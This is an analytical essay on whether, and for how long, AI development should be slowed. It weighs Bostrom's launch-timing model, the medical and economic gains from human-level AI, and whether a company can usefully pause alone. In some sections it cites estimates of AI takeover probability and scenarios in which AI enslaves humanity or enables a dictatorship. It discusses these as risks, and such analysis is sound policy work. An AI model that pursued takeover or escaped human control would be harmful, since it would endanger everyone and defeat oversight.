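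The lives lost during a five-year delay are equivalent to 3.8 percentage points of risk. The running example allowed 5 points for lost lives and wealth together, which is about right if the lost wealth is worth another 1.2. Plan A would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the lives lost in that time are equivalent to about 7.6 points. Kokotajlo estimates the risk at roughly 15% even under the plan, so a reader who counts only existing lives should prefer it if racing ahead would carry a risk above about 22%.

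The break-even figure assumes that everyone who dies during the delay would otherwise have lived for centuries. Most of those people are old, so medicine would have to make them young again. If it could give them only ten more years each, while extinction took forty from everyone, a one-year delay would need to cut the risk of extinction by only about a fifth of a percentage point to break even. The cures wouldn't have to arrive at launch. If they took five years, a one-year delay would push them back to year six, and a year's worth of people would still die before they arrived.

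Besides the ordinary deaths that occur during a delay, existing AI systems could cause a catastrophe while development is paused. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a formal model of how a company might pace its work, compares how much safer an extra month of research makes later development with the danger from existing systems during that month. Bostrom's basic formula leaves this danger out. If those systems carried, say, a 0.5% chance of catastrophe a year, a year of delay would have to reduce the risk from later development by 1.26 percentage points instead of 0.76 to be worthwhile.

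Better medicine during the wait would reduce the number of lives lost to delay. Bostrom considers a case where people become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. A 50-year wait might then mean no more lives lost than a ten-year wait would now. One reader objected that Bostrom, despite his careful modelling, never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity had been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He saw this possibility as another reason to pause as late as possible.

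### Impatience, better lives and caution

In the basic model, every year of life counts equally, regardless of when it comes or its quality. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in three cumulative steps. The table shows how these steps change the results for the two main examples, using his original death rate.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, 50% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 2.6 years | 9.4 years |
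| Later years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | 1.9 years | 6.7 years |
| People are also averse to risk | 2.3 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years at 3% a year makes the 1,400 years worth about as much as 33 years at full value, and the 40 years that people already have worth about 18. This hardly changes the best wait when safety progress is fast, but it lowers the highest worthwhile risk in the now-or-never choice from 97% to about 44%. The paper's most startling number, 97%, therefore applies only to people who care as much about their thousandth year as about next year.

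If life after launch would be much better, waiting postpones something people want, so the best launch date is earlier. This effect levels off once the future is attractive enough. Making it a thousand times better then changes the best date little, because people already want above all to live to see it, and a launch that kills them would prevent that.

Risk aversion pushes the date back again. Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by making each additional year worth a little less than the last, using a rate from health economics research. In both examples, using the correct death rate changes the answer more than any of these adjustments does.

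He also models a version in which nobody knows the risk in advance and safety research can speed up once AGI exists. Developers run repeated tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. These tests are weak, since a system with a 20% risk still passes eight times in ten, but they help. Depending on the scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%, or it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk. This favours slowdowns that end when evidence comes in over slowdowns with a fixed end date, provided the people in charge act on the evidence.

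### The old and the young

An average hides conflicts between people over when to launch. Under Bostrom's rule, with a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 50%, a person of about 85 with a 10% chance of dying each year should want a launch in 8 months. A person of 30 with a 0.1% chance should want one in about 9 years. People who are sick, poor or miserable have more to gain and less to lose, so they should generally prefer an earlier date too.

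Bostrom draws on prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off matter more. If policy gives the worse off extra weight, the best date for everyone is earlier. One could reply that someone who has had seventy good years has already had a full life, and that the young shouldn't have to risk their lives. On that view the best date would be much later. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks a long life seems complete mainly when old age is lonely and painful, and superintelligence might restore health. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

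The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own. Bostrom considers love for grandchildren, but he expects it to roughly cancel out, since young people also don't want to lose their parents and grandparents.

### What people would agree to

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects less to Bostrom's arithmetic than to its inputs, which cover how long and how well people live but mostly leave out what they want. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the trade absurd. He finds it hard to justify overriding that preference on the grounds that people misunderstand their own interests, when a mistake would kill everyone.

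He wants informed consent, as there would be for any dangerous operation. Requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

The researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint in the forum comments, saying that the patient decides in the surgery analogy, whereas Bostrom's calculation resembles a planner deciding for him. Bostrom replied that the patient still needs to know the trade-offs, and that one can work them out without settling who should decide. He added that whatever process decides is unlikely to be ideal or fully legitimate.

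That seems a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström, who is asking what would entitle anybody to act on it. A dying patient could also say that nobody asked her before governments delayed her cure. Commenters in the same thread debated whether the two complaints have equal force. One argued that delayed medicine is a benefit people fail to receive, not a harm someone does to them. Another replied that a man who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation harms the patient, and that a government which blocks AI by force is doing the same. The reply works best if the operation endangers only the patient. Here the operation could kill everybody in the hospital, and most people would let the police stop it even if they felt sorry for the patient.

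Several critics also worry about how people will use the paper, though Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and disown it when challenged. Kulveit expects people to quote the surgery metaphor and forget the assumptions, and Bostrom concedes that this is plausible.

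Another reader pointed out that extinction isn't the worst outcome. If a few people controlled a superintelligence, or if it had terrible goals of its own, everyone else might live for centuries in servitude. The model leaves out fates worse than death, so for anyone who takes that possibility seriously, it makes launching look better than it should. Long lives would also be a danger in some futures, because the medicine that could keep people alive for 1,400 years could keep prisoners alive too.

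### People who don't exist yet

The most serious criticism is of the person-affecting view itself. *It's Good to Create Happy People* describes this as the view that the prospect of a good life is no reason to bring someone into existence. Its slogan is "make people happy, not happy people." On this view, extinction is bad because it kills eight billion people, and the loss of everyone who might have lived later does not make it worse.

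The best-known philosophical objection to the person-affecting view is the non-identity problem. Suppose a couple can have a child now whose life will be barely worth living, or wait and have a different child with a wonderful life. If they don't wait, nobody is worse off, because the first child would otherwise never have existed. The simplest person-affecting views therefore permit them not to wait, which strikes many people as wrong. According to *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, a growing number of philosophers accept this conclusion, while others have developed wider versions of the view that avoid it. The paper argues that a dilemma remains. Still, Bostrom is working with a position that serious people hold.

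Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks the person-affecting view has no place in decisions about the whole world. He compares it to asking what someone should do if they want to stay alive and don't care how many others die for it. He argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on any faint chance of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't call the view correct or endorse it all things considered. He treats it as one of several ethical theories that each get some votes in a "moral parliament", and thinks it is worth finding out what it implies.

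They also disagreed about how far the view matches what people care about. Bostrom noted that governments spend far more on current citizens than on the distant future, and often leave debts to their successors. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all. He thinks almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived out their days happily. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest way, didn't rate human extinction as uniquely bad. The survey result counts somewhat against Habryka, but the same people might answer differently after thinking about it.

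A little concern for future generations can make a large difference in the model. One reader considered a case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, which gave a best wait of 8 months and a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If people were willing to give up a tenth of those years for future generations, they would wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. With the actual death rate, they would give up almost nothing, because the best wait for a purely selfish population is already around 9 to 11 years.

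Counting future people in full reverses the argument. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that humanity loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives for every second it delays spreading to the stars. Galaxies last for billions of years, however, so a delay of ten million years would lose only about 1% of a billion-year future, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. On the person-affecting count, the same reduction justifies a delay of about sixteen months.

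The two papers are consistent. In 2003 Bostrom already wrote that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and should put more emphasis on speed. In the later paper he addresses a different question and leaves the impersonal one for future work.

Defenders of acceleration reject the 2003 argument. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that AI doesn't need its own framework, since people judge housing, medicine and even war with the ordinary tools of policy analysis. A commenter on Bostrom's later paper objected on moral grounds that if 10²³ possible people each count for something, the eight billion who exist count for almost nothing by comparison, and called this a ghastly way to treat them. One can share that discomfort and still think that the end of humanity would be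 worse than eight billion separate deaths.

In practice the two views differ by far less than ten million years, because humanity could also go extinct in other ways while it waits. Suppose nuclear war, engineered diseases and other such threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year (an invented figure), and a successful superintelligence would remove that risk. Someone who wants only to maximise humanity's chance of survival should then wait until the risk from AI falls to 0.001/(0.001 + r), where r is the continuous yearly rate at which that risk falls. This is Bostrom's stopping rule with extinctions in place of deaths. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 50% a year, the best wait is about 7 years, compared with 4.3 for someone who counts only existing lives. If it starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 38 years, compared with 16 to 20.

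## Estimating the benefits that human-level AI still delivers

The figure of 0.76 points for each year of delay is based on the assumption that AI improves no one's health before superintelligence arrives. During a slowdown at human level, though, huge numbers of expert-level AIs would be at work, so the loss from slowing down is the difference between the benefits superintelligence would have delivered and those human-level AI delivers instead.

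### A century of medicine in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. The AI he had in mind, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", is close to what Plan A would keep running throughout its pause. So this medical forecast, which people quote most often for the benefits of racing ahead, is largely about human-level AI.

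Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A few researchers make these discoveries, often several each, so talent seems to matter more than luck. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, with many under way at once.

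He doubts that it could go a hundred times as fast. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and researchers can learn some things only by trial and error. He is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. If he is right, superintelligence would have little advantage over human-level AI in the first year or two, but possibly a large one by the end of the decade. A short slowdown would therefore lose much less per year than a long one.

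### The record so far

AI has already shortened the search for new drugs, but not the testing. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that rentosertib, a treatment for a scarring disease of the lungs, was the first drug with an AI-chosen target and an AI-designed molecule to complete a mid-stage trial. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, took 18 months to go from target to candidate drug, a step that normally takes three or four years. The trial had only 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, those on 60 mg a day gained 98 ml of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost 20 ml.

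The final-stage trial began recruiting in September 2026, and its main result isn't expected before the end of October 2029, according to the trial registry cited in Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster*. The trial alone will take about twice as long as the discovery work did. The company MindRank (2026) reports a similar timeline for its AI-designed obesity drug, which took 19 months to get from the start of the project to American permission for human trials, and about four and a half years to reach the final stage.

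AI may also help by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a 45% success rate in mid-stage trials for companies built around AI, compared with 29% for the whole industry. The data are limited, but if the difference is real, the same number of trials would produce over 50% more successes. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a bile duct cancer drug from a company that combines machine learning with laboratory work. But Isomorphic Labs had raised at least $7.7 billion by November without testing any drug in people, according to BioSpace's *Summit's rejection, Isomorphic's record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer's in the spotlight*.

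This is weak evidence against Amodei's forecast. The drugs now in late trials were discovered with the far weaker AI of several years ago, and he expected powerful AI to arrive in 2026 at the earliest, so his ten years have barely begun. The record is more useful for showing which steps take the most time once discovery is quick.

### Would trials hold up superintelligence too?

Bostrom argues that waiting at human level would save few lives. He accepts that AI just short of superintelligence might bring medical breakthroughs, but new treatments have to pass long trials and then reach patients worldwide. If death rates do change suddenly at that stage, he thinks they are more likely to rise, because the same systems could help people make weapons or set off a war.

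Yet in his model, death rates fall as soon as someone successfully launches a superintelligence. This simplification favours launching, because a superintelligence would still have to show that its drugs were safe, manufacture them and get them to eight billion people.

A superintelligence might get treatments through trials faster. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need a huge study to detect such a small effect. When a treatment works very well, a smaller and quicker trial is enough. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, for example. A superintelligence would presumably find more drugs that work that well. It might also simulate the human body well enough to replace some trials, which would matter most for ageing, where the effects take decades to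 appear.

But large numbers of expert-level AIs could also find some very effective drugs, and governments could speed up trials of drugs found by either kind of AI. In February 2026 the FDA said that one good trial would normally be enough to approve a new drug. BioWorld's *Changing US FDA trial default a global matter* (2026) says that other countries' rules and the demands of those who pay for drugs will limit the effect. So Bostrom is probably right about the first few years of human-level AI, but most of his reasons also apply to the first few years of superintelligence.

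Medicine also needs to achieve less during a slowdown than his argument suggests. If superintelligence will eventually cure ageing, human-level AI only has to keep people alive until then. A drug that gives an 80-year-old with heart disease five more years is a modest advance today, but during a five-year slowdown it could keep her alive long enough to receive the cure, after which she might live for centuries.

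Better medicine reduces the number of people who die during a pause, but it doesn't increase the safety gained by pausing. Bostrom tries an extreme case in which death rates fall to the level he expects after superintelligence as soon as AGI exists. The best pause gets longer, but not dramatically, because most of the safety gains in his model come early and he discounts later years at 3%. With a discount rate of 1.5%, some of the best pauses become very long.

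### How fast the economy would grow

Growth in Plan A reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours. Countries cap growth at a doubling each year by limiting computing power through tradable permits. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend shares out the proceeds. A reader commenting beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote from the scenario in which world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. That averages 70% a year.

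Richard Ngo, who argued for a gradual takeoff, objects that almost nobody wants change this fast. The scenario describes "five centuries in five years". He thinks even committed accelerationists would find that pace destabilising, since they often favour speed because they don't expect this much of it. Kokotajlo expects people to be materially very well off but finds the social effects hard to predict.

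Ngo means this as a criticism of Plan A, but it also undercuts the economic case against slowing down. If people would rather their economy didn't double every year, they lose nothing by forgoing a superintelligence that would make it triple.

Many economists don't believe the premise. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti of Stanford argue that "weak links" will hold growth back. Making a product takes many different tasks, and more of one can't fully replace another. A car factory with unlimited robots still can't sell more cars than it has steel for. Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive and left the rest alone. Output would be multiplied by:

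(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here, s is the share of the economy's costs that those tasks now account for, and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. At σ = 1, no task is essential and output becomes infinite. The paper uses σ = 0.3.

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Infinitely productive AI for cognitive work worth a third of the economy would raise output by 19% (the paper has 18%). Even if AI did 95% of all tasks at no cost, output would rise only about 3.6-fold, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining 5%. Plan A's 200-fold increase therefore requires that almost no work depend on people. These results depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ were 0.75 instead of 0.3, output in the cognitive work example would more than triple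 instead of rising by 19%.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, but almost 10% by 2040 if machines everywhere start improving as fast as computers have. Charles Jones raised the 2040 figure to 13% in a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that growth will be at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. In an Anthropic Institute working paper by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 if AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, but AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in the modest scenario.

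In simulations by RAND, an American research institute, an economy that uses autonomous AI agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that limits AI to tools, and is nearly four times as large by 2045. A steady 3.8-point advantage would make it only about twice as large by then, so a few very fast simulations may be raising the average. But a slowdown at human level would still allow these agents, so the gap is an estimate of the growth lost under a much stricter policy. RAND also assumes that alignment, which the slowdown is meant to help solve, has already been solved.

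### From writing code to shipping software

Software development offers a good test of the weak-links argument because AI entered it early and programmers leave a detailed record of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. These are the increases after adopting everything from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised:

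| Stage of the work | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17-fold |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The gain shrinks at nearly every stage where people still have to review, combine or launch the work. Demirer and colleagues use this pattern to estimate a σ of 0.25, close to what Jones and Tonetti assumed. They also found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in use of those apps in their first three months.

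Delay may explain part of the gap. Autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025, and code can take months to ship, as Quartz (2026) notes. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Still, the study suggests existing models have yet to deliver all their benefits. Companies can reorganise around an AI that has stopped improving, and output can keep rising for years while they do. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI froze at its mid-2026 level, it would change the world over the following 20 years about as much as the internet did.

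As a critic could point out, better models are the quickest way past the human bottlenecks, since an AI that can review code as well as a senior engineer removes the wait for the engineer. But human-level AI can do that review by definition. The bottlenecks that would remain are those where a law requires a person, customers prefer one, or something physical takes time. Superintelligence might build robots and factories faster, but it wouldn't give people more time to try new apps.

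Jones warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms, because an attacker has to break only one link. Slowing AI in the early years could therefore give up little growth at a time when the dangers are already serious.

### What the extra wealth is worth

Comparing lost growth with a risk of extinction requires some estimate of how much people value being richer. Jones (2023) provides one in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He begins with an American who consumes $40,000 a year. People's choices about risk suggest that she values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what she spends.

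He then varies γ, the number economists use for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of income is worth as much as the last. If γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. With γ at 2, even infinite wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7.

Suppose AI brings 10% annual growth but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it runs. In Jones's model, if γ (the coefficient of relative risk aversion) is 1, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards. If γ is 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, the best choice in both cases is not to start.

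Jones also considers a one-time gamble when AI is adopted. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting if the alternative is 2% growth without AI.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because they don't lose value the way extra spending does. The risk of dying from disease and the risk of dying from AI are also the same kind of risk, so a reduction in one can directly offset an increase in the other. The argument that a slowdown would delay benefits should therefore rest mainly on medicine, unless the person making it thinks γ is close to 1. Jones finds it unappealing that a γ of 1 would justify almost any gamble for infinite wealth, and much of economics uses higher values.

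His comparison is between adopting AI and never adopting it, whereas a slowdown only postpones the gain. Houlden (2024) extended the model so that pausing could buy safety, and a correction in 2025 showed that some pause is best for certain settings. The cost of postponement is also easy to work out from Jones's own numbers. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today. Compared with infinite wealth, each year of waiting loses 1/c, and that loss shrinks as the economy grows. If growth is g, the slowdown lasts T years, and r is the 2% by which Jones discounts each later year for impatience and mortality, the share of the future's value lost is:

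r/(7(r + g)) × (1 − e^(−(r + g)T))

For a five-year slowdown, this loss is 1.3% at ordinary 2% growth, 1.1% if human-level AI brings 10% growth, and 0.4% if the economy doubles every year. Read as points, these losses come close to the 1.2 points for lost wealth that the running example needed, even though the calculation assumes superintelligence would make everyone infinitely rich on its first day.

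The loss is larger for poorer people. An American with a quarter of the average income would lose about 4.3 points at 10% growth instead of 1.1, and most of the world is poorer than the average American. With γ at 1, the loss is larger for everyone. If superintelligence would double incomes every year forever, a five-year wait at 10% growth would mean a loss of about 7 points.

In a 2025 interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later, so he understood the harm that slow progress does. He would still make a rough trade of growth for safety, accepting 9% growth instead of 10% as insurance against the dangers of AI. After ten years, that would leave the economy about one year behind.

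### The share of benefits lost

If every new medicine needs five years of testing and rollout, whichever kind of AI invents it, a superintelligence's cures would reach patients in year 5 without the five-year slowdown and in year 10 with it. The lives at stake are those of people who would die between years 5 and 10, who account for the same 3.8 points as before.

Human-level AI starts work at the beginning of the slowdown. Suppose it takes two years longer than a superintelligence to find treatments, so they reach patients in year 7, and that they save half of the people who would otherwise die between then and year 10. That is half the lives in three of the five years, or 30% of the total. The other 70% are still lost, which is 2.7 points. Lost wealth adds 1.1 points if the economy grows at 10%.

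The table compares this middle case with two others. In the pessimistic case, human-level AI saves nobody and the economy grows at 2%. In the optimistic case, its treatments arrive in year 5 and save half of those who would have died, while the economy doubles every year. The last row again assumes that the slowdown halves the risk of catastrophe and creates 4 percentage points of new risk.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
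|---|---|---|---|
| Lives lost | 3.8 points | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Wealth lost | 1.3 points | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| Total | 5.1 points | 3.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Share of benefits lost | 100% | 75% | 45% |
| Slowdown worthwhile if the risk of racing ahead is above | 18% | 16% | 13% |

Even under generous assumptions about human-level AI, nearly half the loss from slowing down remains, and the level of risk that would justify slowing down changes by only about 5 percentage points. A reader who puts the risk of racing ahead at 5%, or at 40%, can therefore decide whether slowing down is justified without knowing how good medicine will be during the slowdown.

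Plan A does worse on this count than a slowdown that begins at human level, because its ceiling also delays human-level AI from 2030 to the mid-2030s. On the middle assumptions, treatments from expert-level AI would reach patients in about 2042, only three years before the superintelligence's cures. The plan would then lose 6.5 of the 7.6 points of lives at stake. If the world reached expert level in 2030 and stayed there for ten years, the loss would be 4.6 points, but developers would have five fewer years to prepare for the systems they would rely on.

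## Estimating what a company loses when it slows alone

The estimates so far assume that every developer joins the slowdown. As of December 2026, however, companies are slowing only individually, and nothing obliges their rivals to follow. While a careful company works on safety, a less careful one may pass it and build superintelligence first. Critics of slowing alone conclude that the careful company would do more good by staying ahead.

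### Anthropic's dropped promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development unilaterally if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. The company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

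Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It says that if one company paused to add safeguards while others kept training and selling AI without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but it gave up the promise because it thought it likely.

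A narrower promise survived in an appendix. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon. Anthropic would then delay until it could argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. That is close to the "burn the lead" option. But the leading companies tend to match each other within months, so clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up would be hard to find. The promise may never take effect. (Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.)

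The newsletter article *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. A promise to stop is useful even if a company never has to keep it, because rivals who believe it have less to fear from holding back themselves.

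In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic argues that more time to deal with AI would probably be good for the world, but that a lone pause, though possible immediately, "accomplishes much less" than a joint one. A lone pause would change which company leads without starting the wider discussion that Anthropic thinks is missing. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

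Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) calls this a vague willingness and points out that Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days later. The release didn't contradict Anthropic's position, since nobody else had stopped, but it does illustrate how little Anthropic has to do under that position until somebody else stops.

Some people who want a pause think Anthropic underrates what one company could achieve by pausing alone. If the leading company gave up billions of dollars because of something it had found in its own models, governments and rivals would want to know what it had found. This is plausible if the company publishes evidence specific enough to frighten other experts. If it only announced that its safety methods weren't good enough yet, competitors could dismiss the pause as a publicity stunt or a business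 mistake and carry on.

### Decker's case for a monopoly

Nicholas Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, goes further than Anthropic and argues that a large lead is itself a safety measure. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Delaying a model to fix its faults is something a company can afford only if it has market power.
2. If the leaders slow down, other companies catch up and the leaders lose that power.
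3. Companies in a close race take bigger risks to get ahead.
4. The present leaders are at least reasonably concerned about safety, and their replacements might not be.

He concludes that people who worry about racing should prefer a monopoly.

One of Decker's readers replied that his argument does not apply to Plan A, which would slow every AI project at once. That is right in that nobody could overtake the leaders without cheating. But Decker had considered a treaty, and part of his argument still applies under one. A shared limit on AI capability stops the companies that reach it while the others catch up. If OpenAI and Anthropic reached the limit in 2030 and five others reached it over the next three years, any end to the treaty would start a race between seven companies instead of two. Decker's argument is therefore weak against a joint slowdown that ends with everyone's AI under good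 control, but it has some force against one that collapses.

The reader also objects that a monopoly on superintelligence would give one company, or the government that controls it, power over everyone else. The reader quotes the AI Futures Project, which complains that one alternative to Plan A offers "too many tempting opportunities for a CEO or President to become AGI-enabled dictator". Perfect alignment wouldn't help, because a perfectly obedient AI would obey the dictator.

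Decker's own view of the danger makes this hard for him to dismiss. He writes that if AI ever destroys or enslaves humanity, people will have directed it to, and that the biggest problem may be keeping AI from carrying out human orders. Someone who believes that should worry more than most about letting one group of people give all the orders. His preference for a monopoly makes more sense for someone who thinks the main danger is misalignment, since a company without competitors could take its time.

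### How long a lead lasts

A company can slow down safely for at most as long as its lead lasts, and probably for less. Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. One check on this estimate is how quickly the top position changes hands. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the second week of November, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first. If OpenAI was right in September, its lead in released models lasted at most a little over two months.

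Release dates are a rough guide to the size of a company's lead, because companies use models internally before they sell them. Anthropic surveyed its researchers in March about how much Mythos Preview was helping them, but announced the model in April. An outsider comparing products in March would have missed it. Rivals may have had unreleased models too, so the true lead could have been longer or shorter than it looked.

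The next step is to adjust the lead for faster progress. Suppose a company is ahead by three months of progress at last year's pace. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and if a rival speeds up by as much, it will make the same progress in six weeks. The same lead therefore lasts less time as AI takes over more of the research. AI can also speed up safety work, so the company may get more of it done in six weeks than it used to, but only where the work doesn't depend on people reading results and making decisions.

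Finally, a company would be unwise to use up its whole lead, because it can't see exactly how close its rivals are and might want to be ahead when it resumes. If it keeps two of the six weeks as a margin, an apparent three-month lead allows a pause of one month. Theft could shorten the pause further, since a rival that steals the model doesn't have to catch up.

A company also has to decide when to use its lead, since it can use each week only once. Bostrom would save it for the last stage before deployment, but a lead can disappear while the company waits. A company that had a two-month lead in September and saved it for a later, more dangerous model would have had none left by mid-November.

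### What a lead can buy

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, estimates that if Anthropic led by three months and used the time to build powerful AI more carefully, the chance of an AI takeover would still be perhaps 20%. He thinks the risk would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years spent well on safety, but he doesn't expect anyone to have a lead that long.

He puts the overall chance of takeover at about 40%. The three months don't explain the whole difference, because the 40% also covers futures in which a less careful company leads.

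A safer way to value the three months is to use Bostrom's rate of safety progress. If safety work halves the remaining risk every year, three months of it removes 16%. For the company to end up at Greenblatt's 20%, it would have had to start from 23.8%, so the pause is worth 3.8 percentage points. Two years at the same rate would have brought the risk down to about 6%. If safety work removes only 10% of the risk each year, the three months are worth about half a point. (The lives lost in a three-month delay amount to another 0.2 points on the other side.)

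The company must weigh this benefit against the chance that its pause lets a rival take the lead. Call that chance q, and suppose the risk would be r percent if the rival reached superintelligence first. The pause then adds q × (r − 20) points of risk through the rival and removes 3.8 through safety work. It is worthwhile as long as it removes more risk than it adds. The table gives the highest q at which a full three-month pause is still worthwhile.

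| Risk if the rival gets there first | Safety progress of 50% a year | Safety progress of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | 11% |
| 30% | 38% | 5% |
| 40% | 19% | 3% |

The case against pausing alone is very strong if safety work is slow, because the company gains so little from the pause that even a small chance of being overtaken outweighs the benefit. If safety work is fast, pausing can be worth a considerable risk of losing the lead, unless the rival is reckless.

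Decker's third step makes pausing look worse. Suppose a close rival leads whichever company wins to cut corners, adding 2 points to the risk. The pause is then worth 1.8 points instead of 3.8, and in the middle row the acceptable chance of losing the lead falls from 38% to 18%.

### How much worse the rival would be

The table's rows depend on a judgement that every company makes in its own favour. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that its staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". According to Fortune (2026), the theory is that no rival will act as responsibly, so Anthropic has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. Critics also quote the company as saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin included the remark in the list of complaints he put to Amodei in *Anthropic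 Versus Anthropic*.

The theory could be true of Anthropic. But staff at several companies can believe it of their own company at the same time, and at most one can be the most responsible. If all of the companies act on it, none of them slows down, even if they would all prefer to.

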